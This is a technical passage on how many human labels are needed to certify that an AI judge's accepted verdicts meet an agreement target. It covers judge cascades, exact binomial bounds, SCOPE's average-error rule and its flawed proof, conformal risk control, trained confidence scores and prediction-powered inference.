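A cascade uses one calibration set for several tests. Jung and colleagues test each of the three judges at δ/3, or 0.033, and calibrate each judge only on the items that earlier judges declined. For each judge, the table shows its average share of all items multiplied by the size of the calibration set, followed by the number of disagreements the exact test allows. The last column shows how many disagreements a single test at the full δ would allow among all the accepted labels.

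| | Labels reaching each judge | Labels each judge accepts | Disagreements allowed at δ/3 | Allowed in one pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% target | 500, 421, 343 | 79, 79, 121 | 2, 2, 5 | 21 |
| ChatArena, 85% target | 500, 425, 239 | 75, 186, 55 | 5, 18, 3 | 38 |
| Auto-J, 80% target | 392, 310, 273 | 82, 36, 48 | 9, 2, 4 | 26 |

On TL;DR, the three tests together allow 9 disagreements in 279 accepted labels, while the pooled test allows 21. The separate tests allow fewer because each has a smaller sample and a smaller share of δ. With 79 labels and the full δ, Mistral-7B could have had 4 disagreements instead of 2.

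Badshah and colleagues use the pooled approach for their two-attempt judge, counting every item that either attempt accepts and applying one exact bound to the total. As with a single threshold, the bound is valid if the thresholds are fixed in advance. To search for thresholds, a developer could use fixed-sequence testing on the pooled counts, trying combinations of three thresholds in a preset order.

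The pooled test no longer guarantees each judge's agreement rate separately. Mistral-7B's verdicts could fall below 90% agreement as long as GPT-4's were far enough above it to keep the overall rate at 90%. This doesn't matter to a developer who needs only the overall rate, which is also what Jung and colleagues set out to guarantee.

### Does the proof cover using the same labels again?

In the cascade's proof, each of the three judges' thresholds has at most a δ/3 chance of giving a disagreement rate above α, so the chance that any judge's rate exceeds α is at most the sum, δ. The overall disagreement rate is an average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one of them does.

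The proof's claim about the second and third judges needs more support. The second judge's disagreement rate is defined on items that score below the first judge's threshold. The proof treats that threshold as fixed in advance, but the calibration labels determined it.

The first judge's test sequence stops at the first threshold that fails, so it doesn't use the labels below that threshold. Of the labels that reach the second judge, only those between the last threshold that passed and the one that failed have already influenced a decision. This band tends to contain more of the first judge's mistakes than usual, since those mistakes caused the failure.

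If the second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it will look worse in the band than it is, and its test will be too strict. If it tends to be right where the first judge is wrong, it will look better than it is and could pass too easily. Language models often share mistakes, so the reuse probably makes the procedure slightly too cautious, but nobody has proved this.

A developer can close the gap by sending the items in the band to a person instead of the second judge. The second judge's calibration set then contains only labels that no earlier test has used. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, those labels are independent draws regardless of the first test's result, and the usual proof applies. The same change works for the third judge. It reduces coverage only slightly if the thresholds are close together, unless a judge fails its very first test, in which case the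 band includes everything above that threshold.

### The reported agreement is too close to the target

In one ChatArena experiment, Jung and colleagues set a target of 80% agreement and used one simulated annotator per judge. Coverage was 77.6%, average agreement on the test items was 80.2%, and 90.5% of runs met the target. These results are hard to reconcile with calibration on only 500 labels.

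With 77.6% coverage, about 388 of the 500 labels fall on accepted items. At a disagreement rate of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 388) = 2.0 points.

At 90% confidence, a threshold passes the exact test only if the judge disagrees with at most 67 of the 388 human labels, a rate 2.7 points below the 20% limit. Average agreement on the test items should therefore be near 82.7%, or higher if δ is split three ways, but the reported average is 80.2%.

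A threshold with a true agreement rate of 80.2% would pass the exact test only about 12% of the time. To shrink the margin to 0.2 points, the developer would need about 65,000 accepted labels, more than twelve times the number of pairs in the whole dataset.

The average and the success rate are also inconsistent with each other. If average agreement is only 0.2 points above the target and 90.5% of runs meet it, the standard deviation between runs must be about 0.15 points, assuming a bell curve. But the threshold is chosen using 388 labels, which should produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

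In the same experiment, GPT-4 without abstention averaged 77.8% agreement and reached 80% in 13.9% of runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. GPT-4 used no threshold, so only the draw of test items could cause this variation, and a standard deviation that large implies test sets of about 420 items. With test sets that small, a cascade averaging 80.2% would meet the 80% target only slightly more than half the time.

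The main results show the same pattern. The table compares the reported gap between average agreement and the target with the gap needed in the calibration labels to pass the exact test.

| | Accepted labels | Reported gap | Gap required by one pooled test | Gap required by three tests at δ/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% target | 279 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 6.8 points |
| ChatArena, 85% target | 316 | 1.2 points | 3.0 points | 6.8 points |
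| Auto-J, 80% target | 166 | 2.1 points | 4.3 points | 11.0 points |

In any one run, the gap on the test items may differ from the gap in the calibration labels, but the averages over 1,000 runs should be similar.

Setting δ = 0.1 only limits failures to at most 10% of runs, and splitting δ three ways should keep them far below that. The cascade misses its target only if the average of three separately tested rates is above α, which by the normal approximation should happen in fewer than 1% of runs. Jung and colleagues, however, describe a success rate just above 90% as what one would expect from δ = 0.1.

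A test on items from unfamiliar models has the same problem. At a 90% target, coverage was 31.8%, or about 159 accepted labels, and even a single test on that many labels requires a margin of about 3 points. Average agreement was only 90.1%, yet 90.7% of runs met the target. If the change of models lowered average agreement, it should have lowered the success rate too.

Skipping the statistical bound would explain the averages, because the observed-rate rule produces agreement close to the target, but success rates with that rule would be near 50%. A much larger calibration set would explain both the averages and the success rates, but ChatArena isn't large enough to provide one. Neither the 2024 preprint nor the conference submission addresses the discrepancy.

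The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, so its guarantee still holds for thresholds fixed in advance. The coverage figures are more doubtful. On TL;DR, average agreement was 90.9% at 55.7% coverage and 95.6% at 28.9%. If three tests at δ/3 require agreement of about 97% to certify 90%, coverage with 500 labels should be below 30% rather than the reported 55.7%. A single pooled test would give coverage of roughly 45%. Both estimates are rough because they assume agreement changes smoothly between the published points.

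### Replications in 2026

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer open-weight judges and the same calibration settings. They tested two cascades, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B, on four datasets at an 85% target. The table shows coverage and the share of runs that met the target when the confidence score came from simulated annotators.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B |
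|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% coverage, 90.8% success | 52.6% coverage, 72.8% success |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% coverage, 46.9% success | 42.5% coverage, 37.0% success |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% coverage, 90.2% success | 84.8% coverage, 74.0% success |
| TL;DR | 45.8% coverage, 73.6% success | 58.9% coverage, 59.0% success |

Only two of the eight settings reached 90%. Jin and colleagues' own confidence score, trained on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, raised the success rate in all eight, but again only two reached 90%. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, uneven confidence would reduce only coverage, so it couldn't explain the misses. The second cascade had higher coverage and lower success than the first on every dataset, as one would expect if its thresholds were looser than the labels could support.

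Li and colleagues used about 1,500 labels per dataset, three times as many, for a harder task in which the judge picks the best of ten answers. The target was 81% agreement, with δ = 0.1. Jung's method met it in 48% to 70% of splits, depending on the judge and dataset. Cascades did no better, meeting the target in 64% to 68% of splits on TL;DR.

Li and colleagues propose that the judge first narrow the ten answers to a shortlist that contains the human favorite at least 90% of the time, then pick one answer from it only when its lead over the others is large enough. With this change, every judge met the target in more than 90% of splits. With GPT-OSS-120B and the best score, coverage also rose from 50–58% to 64–72%. The overall guarantee requires the extra assumption that the shortlist is at least as likely to contain the favorite on items where the judge is confident.

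The published averages contradict these success rates, however. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR with Jung's method, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, yet 53.8% of splits supposedly exceeded 81%. No distribution allows this. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of splits that are at least 4 points above the average to

2.3² / (2.3² + 4²) = 25%.

Rounding doesn't explain the difference. It could be explained if splits in which the judge accepted nothing were counted as successes, but coverage varied by only about 3 points between splits, so there can't have been many of those.

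The two-step results have a smaller problem of the same kind. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, agreement averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 3.2% of splits fell short of 81%, although the inequality allows at most about 2%. The comparison may still be right about which method works better, but the success rates can't be used to check whether 1,500 labels are enough.

Both replications used open-weight judges, and neither tested the strongest commercial models of 2026.

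## Does a guarantee about average error need fewer labels?

Yes, but the guarantee is much weaker. For a 90% agreement target, the rule proposed in *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts a threshold after 10 accepted labels with no disagreements, while the exact bound at 95% confidence needs 29. With five disagreements, the rule needs 60 labels instead of 103. It is meant to keep the disagreement rate below the limit on average over many calibration sets, so nearly half of the individual calibrations can miss the target. The proof that it does this is wrong, although there is a valid proof of a slightly weaker guarantee for a similar rule.

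### What an average allows

With a certificate at 95% confidence, on average no more than 5 in 100 developers miss the target. An average-error guarantee instead pools the verdicts that all the developers accept and limits the disagreement rate in the pool:

P(verdict differs from the human label, given that the score is at least λ̂) ≤ α.

Here λ̂ is the threshold a developer ends up with, and the probability is over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new item.

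Suppose 55 of the developers get a threshold with a true disagreement rate of 8% and the other 45 get one with 12%. If they all have the same coverage, the pooled rate is 9.8%, so the average meets the 10% target even though 45 developers missed it.

Pooling gives more weight to developers who accept more verdicts. If the 45 developers had twice the coverage of the others, the pooled rate would be 10.5%. This is a realistic concern because a calibration set with unusually few disagreements leads to a looser threshold, which raises coverage and usually the disagreement rate.

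A guarantee about average error may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of judges and cares only about the total number of bad verdicts. But a developer with one calibration set gets only one threshold, and the guarantee doesn't limit how high that threshold's error rate can be.

### SCOPE's rule

SCOPE shows the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averages the two probabilities the judge gives answer A. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75 and the verdict is A. Confidence is highest when the average is near 0 or 1, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first gets a low confidence score.

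To test a threshold, SCOPE adds 1 − α for every disagreement among the accepted labels and subtracts α for every agreement. The threshold passes if the total is −1 or less. With k disagreements among m accepted labels, this means k − αm ≤ −1, or

m ≥ (k + 1)/α.

The rule therefore adds one imaginary disagreement to the count and requires the resulting rate to be at most α. SCOPE then uses the loosest threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail.

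| Disagreements seen | SCOPE's rule, α = 0.1 | Exact bound, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |
| 5 | 60 | 103 |

The difference is larger when you plan a sample size. If the true disagreement rate is 5%, an 80% chance of passing at a single threshold takes 30 accepted labels under SCOPE's rule and 179 under the exact bound. But with those 30 labels, a judge with a true disagreement rate of 15% also passes SCOPE's rule 15% of the time.

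SCOPE's margin below α is 1/m, while the exact bound's margin shrinks only as 1/√m. With 1,000 accepted labels, SCOPE allows 99 disagreements and the exact bound allows 84.

A smaller margin means higher coverage. In the earlier example, the judge's disagreement rate is 5% plus 15 percentage points times coverage, and α = 0.15. A developer who knew the true rates could accept 67% of pairs. The table shows the coverage each method reaches in an average sample.

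| Labels | Exact bound, δ = 0.1 | SCOPE's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 66% |
| 500 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | none | 54% |

With 100 labels, however, about 8% of developers would happen to find 14 or fewer disagreements in their sample and accept every pair, even though their true disagreement rate would be 20%.

### SCOPE's results

Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. They calibrated on half of the pairs, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. At α = 0.1, the average error rate on the test pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve combinations. Coverage varied much more:

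| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

These averages don't show how often a single calibration exceeds the error limit. The paper also gives the spread between splits for Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, whose error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in about 46% of splits. Some of the spread comes from which items landed in the test set, but removing that part would hardly change the 46%, because the average is so close to the limit. A user with one calibration set therefore shouldn't count on staying within the chosen error budget, although the researchers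 say in the conference's lay summary of *SCOPE* that the method keeps the error rate within it.

The researchers also varied the number of calibration labels. The table shows coverage and error on MT-Bench for two of the judges, averaged over 500 splits.

| Labels | Llama-3.1-70B coverage | Llama-3.1-70B error | Qwen2.5-14B coverage | Qwen2.5-14B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.0% | 6.9% | 47.3% | 6.4% |
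| 100 | 44.2% | 8.5% | 54.1% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 49.9% | 9.4% | 53.3% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 54.1% | 10.0% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 9.9% | 50.6% | 9.8% |

Badshah and colleagues conclude that 200 labels are enough for nearly full coverage, but the Qwen2.5-14B results suggest a problem. With 100 labels, this judge accepted more verdicts on average than with 1,000. That should have raised its error rate, yet its average error rate was lower.

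The likely explanation is that calibrations in which the judge accepts nothing count as zero error, as in the web-search experiments. In a separate experiment with randomly flipped calibration labels, the paper lists several error rates of 0% next to coverage of 0%. Small calibration sets produce more of these empty results. SCOPE's theorem is about the error rate in the pool of accepted verdicts, to which empty results add nothing. By that measure, the error rate with 100 labels was probably above 10%.

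### Comparisons with the exact bound

SCOPE's appendix compares SCOPE with Jung and colleagues' method, which combines the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing. On MT-Bench at α = 0.1, Jung's method covered 17% to 23% of pairs and SCOPE covered 25% to 54%. But the two methods used different confidence scores. Jung's method used the share of five simulated annotators who voted for the same answer, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. It could accept little more than the unanimous verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exact bound itself reduces coverage.

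*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), the source of SCOPE's acceptance rule, provides a fairer comparison. LEC stands for linear expectation constraints, because the rule limits the average of a simple sum, the number of accepted errors minus α times the number of accepted items. The paper applies this rule and the exact bound to the same scores for question-answering models, with δ = 0.05 and about 4,000 calibration questions from TriviaQA. The table shows the average share of correct answers each method kept.

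| Model and target | Exact bound | LEC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, α = 0.1 | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, α = 0.1 | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, α = 0.05 | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.05 | 62% | 72% |

Even with thousands of labels, the average-error rule kept 5 to 10 points more in these cases. The exact-bound version tried every calibration score as a threshold without correcting for the search, so it is not a valid certificate, and the gap would be wider against one that is.

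### The error in the proof

Both proofs rely on the claim that, at the chosen threshold, the expected loss on a new item equals the expected average loss over the n calibration items and the new item together. That would be true if the threshold depended on all n + 1 items in the same way. But it depends only on the calibration items, and the developer chose it because the calibration labels looked good at that threshold.

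A judge that disagrees with people 11% of the time at every threshold shows that the theorem is false. Suppose the developer has 100 labelled pairs and α = 0.1. SCOPE accepts a threshold if the 10 highest-scoring pairs contain no disagreements, or the top 20 contain at most one, and so on. At least one threshold passes in 66% of calibrations. People disagree with 11% of the accepted verdicts whichever threshold the developer then uses, so the pooled rate is 11%, which is above α.

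If the 34% of calibrations that accept nothing count as zero error, the average error is only 7.2%, so an experiment scored this way would seem to confirm the theorem.

Much larger violations are possible but rare. A judge that guesses at random passes about one calibration in a thousand, and half of the verdicts it then accepts are wrong.

Only a rule that always abstains can keep the pooled rate at or below 10% for every possible judge. An 11% judge can produce any pattern of agreements and disagreements in the calibration set, so a rule that accepts verdicts after seeing some pattern will sometimes accept them from this judge, and 11% of those will be wrong.

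### Why the step works for monotone losses

Wang and colleagues borrow their argument from conformal risk control, a method for limiting the average of a loss. That method needs the loss on every item to be monotone, which here means that a stricter threshold never increases it. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the proof into steps that show where this matters:

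1. Imagine a threshold chosen from all n + 1 items, including the new one. It treats every item alike, so the expected loss on the new item equals the average over all of them, which is at most the target.
2. The real threshold comes from the n calibration items alone, but the rule adds the worst possible loss for the new item. This makes the real threshold at least as strict as the imaginary one.
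3. Because the loss is monotone, the new item's loss at the stricter threshold can't be higher.

SCOPE's loss fails the last step. When a stricter threshold rejects a correct verdict, the loss on that item rises from −α to 0.

The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), shows that the average loss can exceed the target by almost any amount if the loss isn't monotone. It suggests replacing each item's loss with the highest loss at any stricter threshold, but this would make an AI judge always abstain. Each correct verdict falls below some stricter threshold, so it would count as 0 instead of −α, and the total could never reach −1.

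Conformal risk control works for the monotone risk that Basu limited, which is the share of all items that the judge both accepts and gets wrong. Limiting that share is a much weaker guarantee than limiting the disagreement rate.

### What researchers have proved without monotonicity

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* starts from the same sum as LEC but notes that the finite-sample theorem doesn't apply. A developer therefore can't use the paper's asymptotic guarantee to determine whether 200 labels are enough.

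Angelopoulos gives a finite-sample result with a penalty for instability. Remove one item from the data, recalculate the threshold, and count how many places it moves in the ranking of scores. If K is the largest such move for any item, the penalty is

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

With α = 0.1, 1,000 labels and an average K of 5, the penalty is 0.9 percentage points. The paper adds this directly to the error rate among accepted items. But the underlying loss is an average over all items, so the penalty should first be divided by coverage, which would make it 1.8 points at 50% coverage.

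K is small if the observed error rate crosses α cleanly as the threshold falls, and large if it stays close to α over a wide range, as it does for the 11% judge. This probably explains why SCOPE's average error was so close to 10% with 1,000 labels. The developer doesn't know the average K, so Angelopoulos estimates the penalty by resampling the calibration data and leaves a proof for the estimate to future work. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated penalty was 0.6 points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it.

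Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid needing the unknown K by using a worst-case bound. With 100 candidate thresholds and 1,000 labels, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 5.6 points. This is again an average over all items, so at 50% coverage the disagreement rate among covered items could exceed α by up to 11 points. With 10,000 labels, these limits fall to 1.8 and 3.6 points.

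They also prove that, in the worst case, the excess shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of labels. An average-error guarantee that covers every non-monotone loss therefore loses the main advantage of SCOPE's rule, its margin of 1/m. The thresholds of a single judge may behave better than this worst case, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items. But nobody has yet derived a bound from this that a developer could use without estimating K.

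### A similar rule with a valid proof

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, prove a finite-sample guarantee for a slightly different average. They take the share of errors among the accepted items in a batch, count it as zero if none are accepted, and limit its average over calibration sets and batches. This avoids the impossibility above because a rule can meet the limit for an 11% judge by abstaining often enough.

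For agree-or-disagree labels, their method reduces to an earlier one by Jin and Candès. The developer ranks the unlabelled items by confidence and accepts the largest share c of them for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ αc,

where k is the number of disagreements among the calibration items that score at least as high as the last accepted item. The proof requires the calibration and test items to be exchangeable, which random sampling ensures, but it doesn't require the disagreement rate to rise steadily as the threshold falls.

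This method needs almost the same number of labels as SCOPE, because nc is roughly the number of accepted labels. With 250 labels and α = 0.1, a developer who wants to accept 40% of the pool can have up to 9 disagreements among the roughly 100 accepted labels. SCOPE's rule also allows 9 in 100, while the exact bound allows 4 at 95% confidence. Unlike SCOPE, which measures coverage on the calibration set, this method measures it on the batch it is about to judge.

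Counting empty batches as having zero error makes this guarantee weaker than the one SCOPE claims. If a judge accepts nothing in half of all calibrations, the error rate in the other half can average 20% without breaking a 10% limit.

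## Can a better confidence score or unlabelled data reduce the number of labels?

A better confidence score can reduce the number of labels needed severalfold when the judge only just meets the target. In the example below, it falls from 1,864 to 256. But training a score often takes thousands of human labels, and the developer can't use the same labels to certify the threshold. Unlabelled data saves less, about a fifth of the labels in a favourable example. It can also increase the number needed. Neither helps if people disagree too often with the judge's most confident verdicts.

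### Two scores for the same judge

Suppose people disagree with 20% of a judge's verdicts, and the developer wants to accept half of all pairs. A confidence score determines which half the developer accepts, but doesn't change any verdict. The table compares two scores for this judge, with a target of 90% agreement, 90% confidence and an 80% chance of passing.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
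| Disagreement rate, accepted half | 8% | 5% |
| Disagreement rate, declined half | 32% | 35% |
| Chance that an agreement outranks a disagreement | 69% | 73% |
| Accepted labels needed | 932 | 128 |
| Total labels, drawn at random | 1,864 | 256 |

In the third row, pairs in the same half are tied, and each tie counts as half. Improving the ranking by less than five points cuts the number of labels by a factor of seven, because it widens the margin below the 10% limit from 2 points to 5.

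The same improvement saves far fewer labels when the judge already has a wide margin. If a third score lowered the disagreement rate in the accepted half from 5% to 4%, the number of accepted labels required would fall from 128 to 91, which saves 74 labels in total, counting those in the rejected half.

Only the ranking near and above the threshold matters. A score that improves only the ranking of declined verdicts looks more accurate overall but leaves the accepted set unchanged.

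### Why the same labels can't train and certify a score

A flexible model can memorise which of 250 labelled pairs people disagreed with the judge on, and give those pairs low scores. The 100 highest-scoring pairs will then contain no disagreements, even if the judge is bad, and the exact binomial bound will certify a threshold that fails on new pairs.

The simplest solution is a held-out split, as when choosing a threshold. The developer trains the score on one set of labels, freezes it, and certifies a threshold on another set at the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* applies the same principle to certify a complete frozen pipeline, from generating answers to selecting one.

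The training labels can come from public preference data or from last year's labels. A poor match with the new pairs may make the confidence score worse, but it can't invalidate the certificate.

Cross-fitting is meant to let the developer use every label for both training and testing. The developer divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, uses it to score the fifth, and repeats this until every label has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. The developer then pools all the labels for the test.

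Hiding each label from the model that scores its pair doesn't make the binomial calculation valid, so it isn't enough for a guarantee. The labels still influence each other's scores. As an artificial example, suppose people disagree with 50 of 250 verdicts, and the score for each pair is the share of disagreements among the other 249. A pair on which people agree with the judge scores 50/249, or 20.1%, and a pair on which they disagree scores 49/249, or 19.7%. A threshold between those two numbers separates agreements from disagreements perfectly, although the score uses no information about the pair itself. The score the developer deploys also usually comes from another model, trained on all the labels.

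Cross-fitting can be made valid, but it then needs many more labels than a held-out split, so the held-out split is the better choice for certification. The developer can certify each of the five models separately on the part it wasn't trained on, at δ/5, and then assign each new pair to one of the five at random. The overall disagreement rate is an average of the five rates, so it is below α if all of them are. At α = δ = 0.1, each part needs at least 38 accepted labels without a disagreement, or 190 in total, compared with 22 for a held-out split.

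### A score trained to rank verdicts

Jin and colleagues trained a confidence score specifically to rank agreements above disagreements. Like Jung and colleagues, they start with five simulated annotators, each with five example comparisons. They prompt the judge with every possible subset of each annotator's examples, rather than once per annotator, and collect the probabilities it gives the first answer. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a single score.

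The training data consist of pairs of verdicts, one that people agreed with and one that they didn't. The ranking loss is the share of these pairs in which the agreement fails to outscore the disagreement by at least a margin γ. This share changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize, so the researchers minimize a smooth substitute:

log(1 + exp(−(C₁ − C₀ − γ)/0.1)),

where C₁ is the score of the verdict people agreed with and C₀ the score of the other. They add a penalty that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as γ grows. A large margin is harder to achieve, while a small one incurs a larger penalty, and the training procedure looks for the best compromise. The theory behind the penalty limits how often the score misranks new pairs. It doesn't limit R(λ), so the developer still needs separate labels for the certificate.

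For each dataset, the researchers formed 5,000 training pairs from about 3,000 extra examples. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the share of misranked pairs fell from 39% with simulated annotators to 27% on AlpacaEval, and from 36% to 28% on TL;DR. The next table shows the results in cascades calibrated on 500 labels, with an 85% agreement target and δ = 0.1. Brackets show the change from simulated annotators in percentage points.

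| Dataset | Coverage, first cascade | Success, first cascade | Coverage, second cascade | Success, second cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.4% (+4.3) | 94.8% (+4.0) | 54.5% (+1.9) | 82.1% (+9.3) |
| HH-RLHF | 36.9% (+5.9) | 51.6% (+4.7) | 47.2% (+4.7) | 42.8% (+5.8) |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.4% (+4.6) | 92.7% (+2.5) | 85.2% (+0.4) | 77.9% (+3.9) |
| TL;DR | 47.6% (+1.8) | 79.2% (+5.6) | 58.9% (0.0) | 64.3% (+5.3) |

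The first cascade starts with Llama-3-8B and the second with Mistral-7B. The success rate is the share of runs that met the target. A procedure that followed the proof shouldn't miss the target this often, so the changes in the success rate are more informative than the rates themselves.

The trained score never lowered coverage, but it isn't clear that it saved labels. In the earlier example where disagreement rises from 5% to 20%, adding 3,000 labels to the 500 used for calibration would raise certified coverage from 45% to about 60%. That is a far larger gain than the 0 to 6 points in the table. Real judges may have different curves, and Jin and colleagues didn't test using the extra labels for calibration. But a developer who has to buy 3,000 new labels for one certificate should probably use them that way. Training makes more sense if the labels already exist or if the developer will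 use the score for many certificates.

The score also takes more compute to run. Five examples have 31 non-empty subsets, so five annotators require 155 prompts per pair, compared with five for simulated annotators.

Better ranking doesn't always improve a cascade's results. A version trained without the adaptive margin misranked slightly fewer of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on HH-RLHF than simulated annotators did, but the first cascade's success rate fell from 46.9% to 37.9%.

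### Reading confidence from inside the judge

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) train a linear probe, a simple regression on a model's internal activations. After the judge reasons about two answers and gives a verdict, the probe uses the activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is correct. They train it on 4,000 labelled examples to minimize the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The probe needs only one run of the judge, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts and count how many agree.

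The probes were usually much better calibrated than the alternatives, meaning that their confidence was closer to the judge's actual accuracy. But a well-calibrated score can still rank verdicts poorly. If a judge is right 67% of the time, a score that always equals 67% is perfectly calibrated but can't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known correct answers, Llama-70B's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points when the judge stated its confidence in words and 7.7 points with the probe. The chance that a correct verdict received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one barely changed, rising from 58.0% to 58.1%. Across seven judges, this chance ranged from 52% to 71% with the probe. Compared with stated confidence, it rose by 2 points or less for five judges, rose by almost 6 for one and fell by about 2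 for another.

A probe may therefore save few certification labels, even if it makes the scores easier to interpret. Its main weakness in these tests was underconfidence on the easier RewardBench comparisons, which doesn't matter for a certificate because the calibration labels determine the threshold. Probes also require access to the judge's activations, which developers usually don't have for commercial models.

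### Adding judges uses up labels too

Another way to get a better score is to combine several judges. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, account for the human labels that each added judge requires. They divide the labels into three blocks: one to choose the order in which to add judges, one to fit the rule that combines their verdicts, and one to choose among the finished panels. They suggest a default split of 1:2:1.

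The most flexible rule is a table with a separate agreement rate for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that can each answer A, B or tie produce 2,187 combinations, so a few hundred labels leave most of the table empty. A simpler rule gives each judge a weight, which leaves only a handful of numbers to estimate.

On four benchmarks with seven judges, the simpler rules had a lower average prediction error than the table in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of them. Even with the largest budgets, the best table used only 2.5 to 4.1 of the seven judges on average, depending on the dataset.

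The table can be more accurate if the combination of verdicts carries information that the separate verdicts don't. In an artificial dataset where the correct label depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 fitting labels to 0.061 with 1,024. The real benchmarks showed little sign of this kind of dependence.

Choosing among many panels also takes labels, since one may look best by luck. The main comparison of simpler rules had 42 candidates, six rules for each of seven panel sizes. Zhu and colleagues measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and don't certify a threshold, so a developer who wants a certificate needs a fourth block of labels. A developer who instead certified on the block used to choose the panel would need a Bonferroni correction over all 42 candidates. At α = δ = 0.1, that raises the minimum from 22 accepted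 labels to 58, even with one fixed threshold per candidate.

### Using predicted labels for unlabelled pairs

A developer usually has far more pairs than human labels. Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to predict the missing human labels, then uses the real ones to correct for that model's mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) applies this method to certification.

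Take a threshold fixed in advance and consider only accepted pairs. Let L be 1 if people disagree with the judge and 0 otherwise, and let L̃ be the same quantity with the helper's predicted label in place of the human one. With n labelled and N unlabelled pairs, the estimate of R(λ) is

(average of L̃ over the N unlabelled pairs) + (average of L − L̃ over the n labelled pairs).

The first term may be badly wrong, but the second corrects it on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the helper is. Its variance is

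Var(L̃)/N + Var(L − L̃)/n,

compared with Var(L)/n for human labels alone. If N is very large, the method helps when Var(L − L̃) is less than Var(L).

This condition is hard to meet with an AI judge. The difference L − L̃ is nonzero exactly when the helper predicts the wrong human label, so the variance falls only if the helper agrees with people more often than the judge does on the accepted pairs. If the judge's disagreement rate there is 5%, a helper that is right 94% of the time makes the estimate worse. Using the judge's own verdicts as predicted labels leaves the estimate unchanged, because L̃ is then always 0. A helper that meets the condition would be the better judge, so the method makes most sense when the helper is too expensive to run on the whole pool.

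Suppose the helper does satisfy it, and people disagree with 5% of accepted verdicts. If the helper misses the disagreement on 2% of accepted verdicts and wrongly predicts disagreement on another 1%, the variance per label falls from 0.0475 to 0.0299. In large samples, the same precision then requires about 37% fewer labels.

A finite-sample certificate loses much of this saving. L − L̃ can be −1, 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to it directly. Einbinder and colleagues therefore count only the missed disagreements. They split δ between two exact limits, one for the helper's predicted disagreement rate and one for the rate of missed disagreements, and add the limits together. The result is too high by the false-alarm rate because it ignores false alarms.

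With 10,000 unlabelled accepted pairs, α = δ = 0.1, and δ split into 0.01 and 0.09, the predicted rate of 4% has an upper limit of about 4.5%. That leaves 5.5% for missed disagreements, whose true rate is 2%. An 80% chance of passing takes nearly 150 human labels, more than the 128 needed without the helper. If the helper made no false alarms but still missed disagreements on 2% of pairs, 103 labels would be needed, about a fifth fewer than without it.

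Einbinder and colleagues report their gains as tighter error rates, not as labels saved. In one experiment, they certified sets of possible labels for ImageNet photographs, using a classifier with 81% accuracy to predict the missing labels. The exact version of their method beat human labels alone when labels were scarce. A version based on a betting bound did better with more labels. A third version, based on the normal approximation, gave the least cautious results but missed its target in 18% of runs with 130 labels, more than the 10% allowed by δ.

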